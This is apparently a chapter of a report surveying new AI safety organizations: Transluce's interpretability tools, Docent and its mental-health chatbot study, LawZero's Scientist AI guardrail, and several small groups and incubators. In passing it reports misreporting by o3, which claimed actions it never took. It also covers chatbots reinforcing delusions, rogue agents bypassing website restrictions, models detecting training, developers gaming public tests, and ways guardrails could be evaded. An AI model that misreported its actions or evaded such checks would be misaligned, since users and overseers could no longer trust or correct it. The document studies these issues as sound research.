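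The founding document is a letter signed "Jacob and Sarah". They argued that outsiders need their own tools for examining AI, because even experts cannot reliably predict how a system will behave once people use it, and the companies building AI have a conflict of interest when they judge the safety of their own systems. Transluce wanted these tools to be scalable, with AI doing most of the work, because a model's internal activity and possible behaviours are too extensive for people to check by hand. It also wanted them to be open, so that anyone could check the tools for faults.

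The founders planned to release their tools as open-source software and start by using them publicly on models that anyone can download. Once outsiders had checked the tools, Transluce would work with AI companies and governments to bring their internal tests up to the same standard. Transluce gave its mission on an early profile page as advancing "an industry standard for responsible AI deployment".

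Transluce is a 501(c)(3) charity registered as Clarity AI Research Inc. The founders' letter doesn't include the date of incorporation or the names of the first funders. Siviq ranks Transluce's net margin above that of 95% of similar nonprofits, so at some point it took in money much faster than it spent it.

The founders wrote that an independent nonprofit could lead a public discussion of best practices. Transluce later added, in an appeal on Manifund, that philanthropic money let it design its technology openly and in the public interest. Neither document gives a reason for not running a university project instead, but hiring was probably one. Transluce competes with AI companies for engineers and scientists, and one of its job advertisements offered $250,000 to $500,000 a year, about three and a half times what Timaeus had offered.

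### Three tools at launch

The first tool described neurons, the small units inside a language model that respond strongly to some pieces of text and weakly to others. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Transluce started with, has about 460,000 of them. Transluce used other language models to write a short English description of what activates each neuron.

The second tool, Monitor, let a user chat with a model, see which groups of neurons were active, and turn them up or down. A reader of the founders' letter tried it on a spelling question. Llama had said that "berry" has no r's, and Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, probably because "Rs" is a common abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

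The reader had spent some time trying to debug such errors with sparse autoencoders, the method behind Goodfire's first product. The repair, the reader noted, resembled one for another well-known mistake, in which a model gets the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 wrong. (9.8 is larger, by 0.69.)

A single corrected answer is weak evidence about the cause of an error, because almost any disturbance might change a model's answer. A better test would suppress the same neurons while asking about other words, then suppress an equal number of unrelated neurons for comparison. Monitor made such tests much easier to run.

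The third tool was an "investigator agent", a language model trained to search for prompts that bring out a behaviour the user describes. It only needs to exchange messages with a model, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-4o. The other two tools need access to a model's internal workings, which companies rarely give outsiders.

Transluce later trained its investigators to find rare behaviour that could arise in a realistic conversation. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations. A tester who samples 1,000 conversations at random has a 1% chance of seeing it, but a service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases. Transluce used the method to discover that some downloadable models tended to recommend self-harm.

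Describing single neurons was unfashionable in 2024 because of superposition, but later research supported it. In November 2025 Transluce reported that a fairly small number of neurons can account for how a model does a task. A year later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that short descriptions fit neurons well and that researchers can predict when neurons will activate.

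Transluce has since moved towards using models to answer questions about another model's internal activity, so that users would not have to read neuron descriptions. In August 2026 it published work on extending this approach to trillion-parameter models.

### A model that invented its own actions

Transluce tested a version of OpenAI's o3 before its release and reported in April 2025 that the model repeatedly claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. In one case, according to TechSpot, it said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro. Such claims are worse than ordinary errors because users may trust an answer on the grounds that the model says it has checked it.

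Chowdhury suggested that the reinforcement learning used for OpenAI's reasoning models might amplify problems that later stages of training normally reduce. TechSpot thought Transluce's findings supported this idea. The findings establish that the behaviour exists, but researchers would have to compare versions of the model from different stages of training to find its cause.

The report came six months after the launch and was about a closed model from a leading company, so Transluce soon moved past the first stage of its plan. But it kept its promise to inform the public. By its own account, more people on social media saw the report than saw OpenAI's announcement of o3.

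### Reading what agents did

An AI agent that works for hours leaves a long transcript of its commands, their results and its reasoning. Most tests record only whether the agent passed or failed. Docent, now Transluce's main product, uses language models to search large collections of transcripts and explain why agents succeeded or failed.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), for example, examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models complete complex tasks by typing commands. When Transluce ran the test itself, the gap was 11.4 points. It used Docent to compare one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks, and within an hour it found that timeouts probably explained the gap. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its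 runs and the older one in 29%. The newer model tended to choose slow methods, such as long training runs, and the instructions didn't mention a time limit.

The newer model was ahead by 7 points on tasks where neither model ran out of time. This does not show that it is better overall, because the excluded tasks may include ones it would have failed even with more time. But a company with no strict deadline could easily have chosen the wrong model from the published scores.

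By the time of the Manifund appeal, more than 25 organizations had used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Apollo, Palisade and the investment firm Bridgewater. Docent also contributed to the safety analysis of Claude 4 before its release. Docent's adoption is the clearest success of the founders' plan to get AI-driven tools to both companies and their outside evaluators.

### Simulated users in crisis

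Transluce's largest published study, released on August 31, 2026, examined how chatbots respond to people experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The researchers could not responsibly expose people in crisis to models that might harm them, so they had AI systems play the users. This also let them test every model with the same simulated users.

Transluce created 157 simulated users to test 77 model versions that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The study produced more than 50,000 conversations, about four for each pairing of user and model, averaging roughly 20 messages each. Automated judges checked each conversation for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user reach another person. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours. Seven of them have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other seven are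 more exploratory.

To make the simulations realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic analysed how people talk to their chatbots about mental health. They scanned a week of conversations and gave Transluce anonymized patterns but not the conversations themselves, according to Fried and Mills (2026) in *AI safety gaps*.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they encouraged users to seek human support much more often. They still had trouble when a user presented the problem as a task. For instance, many would help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested the user was writing about their own situation.

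Fried and Mills reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply. A model might urge the user to get help and then supply the text they had asked for. A test that only checks whether a reply mentions a crisis line would count such a reply as a success.

Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so a 36% rate does not mean that a model reinforces delusions in a third of real conversations with people who have them. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates. Transluce also had people label some conversations to check the automated judges.

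Another possible weakness is that testers usually reach models through the developer interface, while most people use an app. With special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Transluce compared the two and found that current models were generally no safer in the apps, apart from banners listing sources of help. It could not compare them for the older models because the apps no longer offered those models. The old apps may have had safeguards that the study missed, so it may overstate the improvement over time.

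Other research is less encouraging. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often did not refer users to help. Both results may be right, since models can improve a lot and still fail often.

Transluce named child safety in its appeal and has advertised for researchers to work on it, but no title on its list of publications up to early November 2026 mentions children. Schwettmann told Axios that the method might next be applied to eating disorders, manipulation and political persuasion.

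### Will companies train for a public test?

A reader of the launch letter objected that the public "will Goodhart any metric you hand over to it". Goodhart's law is that when people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. The reader suggested running tests as a service instead, so that the evaluator would know how many times a company had tried to pass.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when a company has made many attempts. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 slightly different versions, each with the same independent chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An evaluator who knew about all 20 attempts would give that pass little weight, but if the company runs a public test in private, outsiders may see only the pass.

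The mental health study is vulnerable to this problem because Transluce published the conversations, the profiles of the simulated users and the instructions for the judges. This did not affect the first results, because Transluce had finished testing before the release. But developers could train their next models on all 157 simulated users, and those models could then do well on the test without treating real people any better. Schwettmann said Transluce would also release the evaluation tools by the end of 2026.

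Transluce's methods partly address this problem. Investigator agents and simulated users can produce new conversations for every round, so there is no fixed set of questions to memorize. Docent can help people see how a model earned its score, which makes some kinds of cheating easier to spot. But if the judge is public and stays the same, a developer could still train a model to score well with it, even if the simulated users change.

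Secrecy also has a drawback, since outsiders cannot exactly repeat a private test such as Gray Swan's. A reasonable compromise would be to keep each round's users and part of its judging private until testing ends, then publish the round. The test would be less open for a few months, but researchers could still check the results.

### Openness in practice

Transluce already accepts some limits on what it publishes. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it warns developers before revealing serious security flaws, including methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects. It does not follow this procedure for most problems with a model's behaviour, partly so that it stays free to publish them and companies remain under pressure to fix them.

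Its work inside OpenAI is a harder test of the principle because OpenAI keeps results about internal models secret and can also request redactions. Transluce has promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, so readers will at least know where information is missing.

Transluce does other work that doesn't require a company's permission. In September 2026 it reported finding traces of rogue AI agents on urlquery.net, a public website. Some agents appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government sites. Volunteers have continued the search, and in October they described agents trying to get around a website's restrictions while taking benchmark tests. They found no evidence that the agents had succeeded. In several cases, nobody could tell from the public traces which model was responsible or who was running it.

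The founders hoped for an industry standard, which led Transluce to found the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that it also chairs. Transluce's *Governance* lists the forum's first standard, AEF-1, from December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence in outside evaluations. The forum's later letter on embedded evaluators now has more than 200 signatures.

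AEF-1 is narrower than the standard the founders had in mind. It covers the conditions under which evaluators work, not when a company may release a model, and companies have no duty to follow it. But it has already had some practical effect. Transluce disclosed how well its mental health study met AEF-1 and published a template of the agreements it had signed with three developers, so other evaluators can ask for similar terms.

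### Donations and earned income

At the end of 2025, Transluce was trying to raise $11 million for the year, including $2 million through Manifund. About 60% of the money would expand its existing research, with ten times as much computing power. Another 15% would pay for tests of new models and of urgent public concerns, such as child safety. The rest would go to governance, new research subjects and overhead.

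Transluce already got about 20% of its funding from earned revenue. It wanted donations as well because they would keep it going while it built "a sustainable business", let it put the public interest first when customers wanted something else, and help it hire senior people and make longer-term bets.

The second reason is sound while sales are a fifth of the budget, because Transluce can afford to lose a customer. It would weaken if the first aim succeeded and sales paid for most of the work. Transluce would then need either large continuing donations or customers varied enough that no single one mattered much.

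So far, the sales do not seem to have compromised Transluce's independence. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received no revenue directly from AI developers in 2025 and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. Its earned income must therefore have come from other customers, including the European Union's AI Office, for which it works as a contractor. The policy allows Transluce to charge developers for future evaluations if it discloses the payment.

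The donations Transluce receives are a more immediate concern. In 2025 Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees another 6%, all as unrestricted gifts from their personal holdings. METR refuses such gifts. Transluce accepts them but gives funders no control over its findings, and it bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's models. These rules protect individual studies, but Transluce still depends on people whose wealth probably rises and falls with the companies it examines.

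## LawZero: a large nonprofit started by a senior scientist

LawZero is a nonprofit in Montreal that wants to build a powerful AI system with no goals of its own and use it to check what other AI systems do. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, launched it on June 3, 2025. Unlike Transluce and most of the other new organizations, which examine models that companies have already built, LawZero proposed to build a different kind of model. It started with about $30 million, about 200 times as much as Timaeus. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million more.

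### A launch with $30 million

Bengio founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for research on deep learning. He turned to safety research in 2023, after seeing how quickly private companies were progressing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the scientific plan four months before the launch. Twelve of the paper's 13 authors were affiliated with Mila, where LawZero began as a project, much as METR began inside ARC.

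LawZero became a Canadian nonprofit corporation in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Mila stayed on as its operating partner. In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) reported a technical team of more than 15 researchers and named five donors: the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages funds for other donors, including a fund of Tallinn's, so it may not have been a separate source of money.

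The announcement did not give a total. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put it at $30 million. A Canadian article, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, gives $40 million, which is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars.

LawZero said it chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". Bengio doubted that commercial developers such as OpenAI would stay true to their original missions, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*.

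### The case for an AI without goals

Bengio calls his proposed system Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Bengio argues that a system with a lot of all three is dangerous because almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources. He wants to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

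He also thinks that current training gives models goals nobody chose. Models first learn to imitate the writing of people, who want to survive and sometimes lie. Developers then reward answers that users like, which can teach a model to please people rather than inform them. Apollo's tests of scheming support this, although the dispute over Palisade's shutdown experiment showed how hard it is to tell an unwanted goal from a clumsy attempt to follow instructions.

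The next premise is that a system can understand the world without wanting anything from it. This is plainly true of a weather model, which has no preference about where a storm lands. It is less obviously true of a system that must predict people, companies and the effects of its own answers.

LawZero therefore has to show that training can keep goals out of an AI, and it relies on two rules to do this. One is to separate facts from claims. If a newspaper writes that a bridge is safe, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would record only that the newspaper wrote this on a certain date, and would treat the bridge's safety as an unknown fact that might explain the article. A user who asked about the bridge would then get the probability that it is safe.

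The other rule, "consequence invariance", forbids developers from rewarding the system for the effects of its answers. A prediction that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. If training rewarded predictions for coming true, a system might learn to make them come true. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so causing a bank run would earn it no reward. The rule also stops developers from choosing between versions based on how well they worked in use, which is how most products improve.

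Finally, Bengio expects such a system to become safer with more computing power. Given the same starting assumptions and data, each question has one correct probability, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. If so, developers would not have to choose between a capable system and a safe one.

### How it would block an action

Scientist AI would first serve as a guardrail that checks another system's actions before they take effect. In the design that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, the guardrail estimates the probability that an action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of the rule. It blocks the action if that probability is above a set threshold.

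Suppose an agent has to free up space on a shared drive, as in Gray Swan's cheating test, and must not destroy other people's work. It proposes to delete a large file that nobody has opened for a year. The rule might protect only files in current use, or also files that somebody will need later. Scientist AI estimates a 0.1% chance that the file is in current use and a 4% chance that somebody is using it or will need it. The operator has set the threshold at 1%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. If the guardrail had used only the narrower meaning, it would have allowed the deletion.

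*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) refined the test by comparing the odds of harm with and without the action. The deletion's 4% chance of harm is equivalent to odds of 1 to 24. If leaving the drive full carries a 0.5% chance of harm, or odds of 1 to 199, the deletion multiplies the odds of harm by about eight, and a guardrail that allows at most a fivefold increase would block it. If the full drive threatened to crash an important system and carried a 3% chance of harm, the deletion would raise the odds by only about a third, and the guardrail would allow it.

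### Could training produce a dishonest guardrail?

The 2026 paper, LawZero's most substantial result so far, gives a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To let a difficult harmful plan through, a predictor would usually have to underestimate the danger of many separate steps.

Suppose a plan has 30 steps, and a randomly chosen predictor has an independent 50% chance of underestimating the danger of each. Fewer than one predictor in a billion would underestimate all 30. Even if training accidentally made such predictors 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting one would be below one in a million. The theorem likewise multiplies the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error by the most that training can increase that share.

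The theorem is reassuring only if those two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but have not measured them. The example also assumes that errors are independent, but a neural network's errors often have a common cause, so one blind spot could make it underestimate every step at once. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments that could test them.

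### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and his colleagues conceded in 2025 that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask it what to do next to reach a goal, do it, and ask again with a record of the results so far. The researchers said technical guardrails, security and laws must prevent this. That is reasonable, but it means the design itself protects much better against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

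LawZero is also working on its own agents. It says separate, inspectable code would handle any actions, and the predictor would check them for danger. The launch announcement presented Scientist AI only as non-agentic, though the 2025 paper had suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails, could be a good starting point for safer agents. The 2026 safety argument does not cover such systems.

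An agent might also emerge inside the predictor without anyone building it. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that a powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something like lasting goals could arise wherever its model of the world was wrong. The paper had proposed several defences, including keeping no memory between questions and letting users ask the system to predict as if its answer had no effect on the world. The system would also favour simple theories, halving a theory's initial probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. A hidden agenda that took ten bits to describe would therefore make a theory's initial probability 1,024 times lower.

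The reader found the paper's answers incomplete and saw no "assurances of safety" in the approach. The argument from simplicity is the least convincing answer, because it applies to the theories the system considers and not to the neural network that evaluates them. In 2026, Bengio and his colleagues acknowledged that the network could in principle hold beliefs it never states, but argued that a hidden agent would still have to make many coordinated errors to do serious harm. That argument depends on the assumptions behind the theorem.

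### Usefulness and unfamiliar dangers

A system that only answers questions may be less useful than one that carries out tasks, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents. Bengio replies that much of science does not require an agent. Scientist AI could propose the experiment most likely to decide between two theories, and people could carry it out. The guardrail is his better answer, because a company could adopt it without giving up its agents.

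However, a guardrail has to predict an action's effects accurately and quickly. Calculating exact probabilities would take far too much computation, so LawZero must approximate them, and it has yet to show that its approximations can keep up with the best agents. False alarms could also make the guardrail impractical. If an agent takes a million actions, ten of which are dangerous, a guardrail that wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones would stop about 10,000. The operator would be tempted to raise the threshold for stopping an action, and the guardrail might then miss some of the ten dangerous ones.

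The estimates may be least accurate for new kinds of danger, because there is little data about them. To address this, Bengio proposes that Scientist AI consider several theories at once, report its uncertainty, and refuse to answer or block the action when the risk is unclear. This should help if at least one theory includes the danger, but if none does, the system could confidently report a low risk. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the available data would be enough to recognize the relevant hazards. It also does not cover attackers who word their requests to fool the guardrail, although Gray Swan's competitions suggest that a widely used guardrail would face many of them.

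### Two governments as backers

Within months of the launch, a grant from the Gates Foundation helped bring LawZero's total funding to more than $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. During the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Canadian and German ministers signed a declaration naming LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation.

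On September 16, the Canadian and German governments announced up to C$300 million (about US$220 million) in funding for LawZero (LawZero, 2026). The full amount would be about seven times what LawZero had at its launch and more than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero also has support from the chipmaker Nvidia.

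This funding is hard to reconcile with LawZero's founding promise to be insulated from governments. Its home page now thanks its "government partners" and describes it as insulated only from market pressures. At the launch, LawZero wanted AI to be a global public good, whereas Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way to strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". The two aims are compatible as long as LawZero shares its results, but they could conflict if a government wanted to keep a useful system to itself. LawZero has some protection because two governments back it, so it doesn't depend on either one for all its public money.

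### Fast fundraising, slow research

LawZero recruited experienced leaders, as it had promised. Sam Ramadori, formerly chief executive of BrainBox AI, became co-president alongside Bengio. Iulian Serban leads research and development. The 2026 safety paper has 16 authors, ten of whom worked at LawZero and four at Arb Research. LawZero's site has a page on Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, but does not state his role at LawZero.

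Most of LawZero's main publications explain or defend Scientist AI. An exception on its research page is an experiment with existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, which switches off parts of a network and is sometimes used in training. A model might therefore detect that it is being trained, as models already detect that they are being tested.

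LawZero's 2025 plan was to adapt existing language models as guardrails in the short term and train a full Scientist AI from scratch in the long term. It wanted to have something useful ready whenever dangerous systems arrived. But in November 2026 Be Giant still put the demonstration of its first working products in 2027. The July paper specified what the step separating facts from claims must achieve, but did not provide a finished method for it.

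Bengio's reputation probably helped LawZero raise $30 million for an idea that nobody had tested at scale. It also gave him access to ministers whom younger founders would have struggled to reach. Timaeus had to produce results for more than a year before receiving its first seven-figure funding, while Transluce released three working tools on the day it launched. LawZero's task is harder because it is trying to replace the usual way of training AI, and it says it needs the new computing infrastructure to pursue its research at scale.

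## Small organizations, incubators and closures

Most AI safety groups founded from 2023 to 2025 had five people or fewer, and several closed or changed course before they became well known. LawZero was larger, with more than 15 researchers when it launched.

### Counting organizations and staff

The most detailed count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. It estimates that 67 active organizations had 604 full-time staff working on technical AI safety, and that another 49 had about 500 people working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. In 2022 the same author had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

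The author searched for organizations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made "an intuitive guess" at the number of staff. According to the fitted curves, the number of technical organizations grew by 24% a year from 2010 to 2025, and their staff by 21%.

The first version of the list includes ten technical groups founded in 2023, 15 in 2024 and five in the first nine months of 2025. Among them are government bodies, university groups and a team at Meta. Twenty of the 30 had five staff or fewer, and these 20 employed 59 people in total, compared with 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute.

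These figures are rough. The first version omits Irregular and lists ten staff at LawZero, which had reported more three months earlier. It also has two entries for Apart Research, which runs research competitions. Readers pointed out that it left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety but don't use that term.

The analysis also assumes that every organization has always had as many staff as it has now. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year DeepMind was founded. This makes the early totals too high and staff growth look too slow, as the author acknowledged.

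The other flaw probably makes the number of organizations seem to grow too fast. Someone who searches the web in 2025 will easily find groups that still exist, but may miss those that have closed. Suppose 40 groups were active in 2022, ten of them later closed, and 67 were active in 2025. The real growth rate would be 19% a year, but a list that missed the ten would start from 30 and show 31%. The analysis records only three closures among 70 technical organizations, and all three had started before 2023.

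### Orthogonal: one researcher and a formal goal

Tamsin Leake announced Orthogonal in spring 2023. It worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. Leake already had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and expected several researchers to join full-time. Other groups hoped to "buy time" for research by restraining AI systems, and Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* of wanting to do that research.

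*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023), published under Leake's online name, describes a two-part plan. Orthogonal would first write a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and then design an AI that could pursue such a goal. Its best candidate for the goal was QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. Roughly, the AI would have to work out what a particular person would have answered if asked a different question, and use such answers to define its goal. The appeal is that nobody has to list human values in advance, but the AI would need a precise mathematical way to locate that person and that question in its model of the world.

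Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a $55,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to Orthogonal in July 2023. Timaeus started with well over twice that amount a few months later. Orthogonal collected donations through a charitable giving site, so it was probably a nonprofit or had a fiscal sponsor.

Leake and Julia Persson later published a mathematical version of QACI, which was progress on the first part of Orthogonal's plan. In the 2025 count, Orthogonal had one staff member. It is unclear whether it is still active. Even if it is, its work might be hard to find, because Leake planned to share much of it only through unlisted posts, fearing it would help people build more powerful AI.

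### Simplex: a theory from physics

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex in 2024. Shai had spent more than a decade in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford. Riechers, a theoretical physicist, had turned down a tenure-track post to work on AI safety. *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024) is an interview with them about their method, which comes from the study of how to predict random processes.

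For example, a source might print A, then B, then either letter at random, and repeat this cycle. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know which of the three positions comes next, so each has a probability of one third. Then an A appears. The first position always produces an A, the second never does, and the third does half the time, so the A came from the first position with probability two thirds and from the third with probability one third. The next letter is therefore B with probability two thirds. If it is a second A instead, that A must have come from the first position, and the letter after it will be B.

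Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one position. An ideal reader's probabilities move from point to point as letters arrive. With more complicated sources, the points can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and Riechers predicted that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, would develop the same pattern in its internal activity when trained only to guess the next symbol. They found the fractal when they tested small transformers.

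This is good evidence for the theory because a fractal is a specific prediction, hard to match by chance. But the experiments used artificial data, and the founders acknowledged that the mathematics applies most naturally to perfect predictors, which real models are not.

In its funding application, Simplex proposed to test the theory on more realistic data, build benchmarks for other safety methods, and develop a science of what AI systems can do. The benchmarks are the most immediately useful part, because researchers who create the data know what structure a network has to learn and can check whether a tool such as Goodfire's sparse autoencoders finds it. They can't do this with a commercial language model, where nobody knows that structure.

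Simplex's first money came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, along with $30,000 in early commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It wanted to hire two scientists and two engineers for a year, but the 2025 count still included only the two founders. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) reports that by August 2025 Simplex had a grant from the Astera Institute, a science nonprofit. Astera's *AI Safety* now describes Simplex as the institute's largest effort to make AI safer through a better understanding of intelligence. Astera also lists Riechers as part of Obelisk, one of its programmes. Simplex did not state its legal form in the application, and it now seems closer to a team inside a larger institute than to a separate organization.

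### Catalyze Impact: finding founders and their first donors

Orthogonal and Simplex started without an incubator. Alexandra Bos founded Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator, in 2023 to help people who wanted to start a safety organization but lacked a co-founder, business experience or contacts with donors. Stan van Wingerden of Timaeus sat on its board.

In *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, Catalyze Impact originally planned to bring up to 20 people together for three months, with two of those months in London. Researchers would need a good track record and a promising idea, and generalists would need about two years of project management experience. A panel of experts would judge the ideas on their path to impact and potential to grow. Participants would try working together before choosing a co-founder, and would present their plans to donors at the end.

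Catalyze asked for $635,000 and had raised about $130,000 by mid-2024, which paid for a smaller program that ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS and an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, gave $15,000 of his Manifund budget because few MATS participants had experience starting anything. He also suspected there might not be enough senior researchers to lead many new groups.

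Eleven organizations took part in the cohort. According to Catalyze's introduction, they included a company that builds boxes to detect tampering with AI chips, a nonprofit that protects insiders who speak out against AI companies, and a group that records the brains of mice, hoping to emulate a whole brain. Three were for-profit companies, and most of the others were, or expected to become, nonprofits. The organizations sought amounts from $50,000 to $2 million.

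Catalyze Impact's donor network usually offers a new nonprofit about $50,000 to $300,000, according to the incubator's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*. In 2025 Catalyze named three promising graduates. Luthien had received nearly $190,000 from the network, Coordinal Research had received $110,000, and Wiser Human, which studies how AI agents might escape controls, had received $15,000.

Participants estimated that the programme had saved them about 11 months on average. This is encouraging, but people are not good at judging how they would have done without help. Funding is a more objective measure. One of Catalyze's targets was for at least 30% of the organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, but it does not seem to have reported whether they did. A March 2026 copy of its website, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, mentions about 15 incubated organizations,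 most of which had raised six- or seven-figure sums, but not how many were still active.

### Luthien and Seldon Lab

Jai Dhyani started Luthien as a nonprofit in Seattle. He was an engineer who had worked at Meta and Amazon, and with METR while at MATS. Luthien works on AI control, an approach developed at Redwood Research in which the operator assumes that a model may be working against its users and builds checks to contain it even if it is. Dhyani wanted to turn this research into software for companies and hoped to raise $500,000. His first grant came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also supported Simplex.

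In early 2026 Luthien announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. The immediate reason was that it had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco accelerator that accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien also thought companies were adopting AI coding agents faster than donors could make decisions, and it was still waiting for the tax authorities to recognize it as a charity. Dhyani now had a co-founder, Scott Wofford.

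Luthien cited Apollo's conversion as a model, but its own was simpler. It paid nothing for intellectual property because, it said, the founders had assigned theirs directly to the new company. It did not explain how this applied to work funded by the nonprofit's donors, saying only that it had contacted all its supporters and dealt with their grants case by case.

Luthien's charter allows for a director chosen by an outside body to guard the company's mission, but the company has postponed the appointment and set no deadline. The founders' shares carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. With that majority, they can stop investors from changing the mission, but they could also change it themselves.

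Finn Metz, who had worked in venture capital and private equity, and Esben Kran, a co-founder of Apart Research, run Seldon as a for-profit company. It invests in start-ups working on AI security, helps them find customers and investors, and advises them on governance. Seldon's early website, *Developing the Future of AI Safety Acceleration*, offered $500,000 to $1 million per company. When Seldon later sought teams for its second group, it promised money up front but did not say how much. That group was to have five to ten teams and run from January to April 2026.

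Seldon raised part of its own funding through Manifund, where donors could buy a right to future shares in Seldon. Any profit would return to their Manifund accounts to be donated again. Seldon had also received $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and undisclosed sums from private investors.

The companies in Seldon Labs' first group, which included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, together raised more than $10 million. When a reader asked how much of this would have happened anyway, Kran replied that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, had blocked a predatory investor, and had helped companies reincorporate as public benefit corporations. That investment is less than 6% of the total, though Kran also credited Seldon with the success of Workshop Labs' funding round. Seldon Labs acknowledged that some of its companies might drift away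 from safety.

### Coordinal, and three other endings

Coordinal Research's closure is the best documented of any technical group's from these years. Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau entered Catalyze's programme with separate plans to automate safety research, then began working together in early 2025. A researcher would describe an experiment, and the pair's system would write the code, run it and report the results. Their grant applications failed, so they set up an ordinary Delaware company and took $125,000 from an investor in exchange for future shares.

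The founders parted in October 2025, and Mehta's partnership with a second co-founder lasted less than three months. Mehta then spent about $30,000 on computing to improve the system's results on METR's set of AI research tasks. The average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches METR's own solutions. But a friend who tried the app could not work out how to use it. Mehta was exhausted and decided to continue only with new funding. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving turned down a request for $1 million, citing too little research experience.

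In his account of the failure, Mehta blamed both himself and the circumstances. He had tried to be a manager, a researcher and a software engineer at once, and he had shown his work to too few people. He thought he should have published the test results six to ten months earlier. AI companies also built similar tools faster than he could, and Anthropic's Claude Code replaced much of his early work. Investors mostly wanted security software, while nonprofits had to convince effectively one large donor. He concluded that a small grant may be worse than none if it keeps a founder going without paying for the work.

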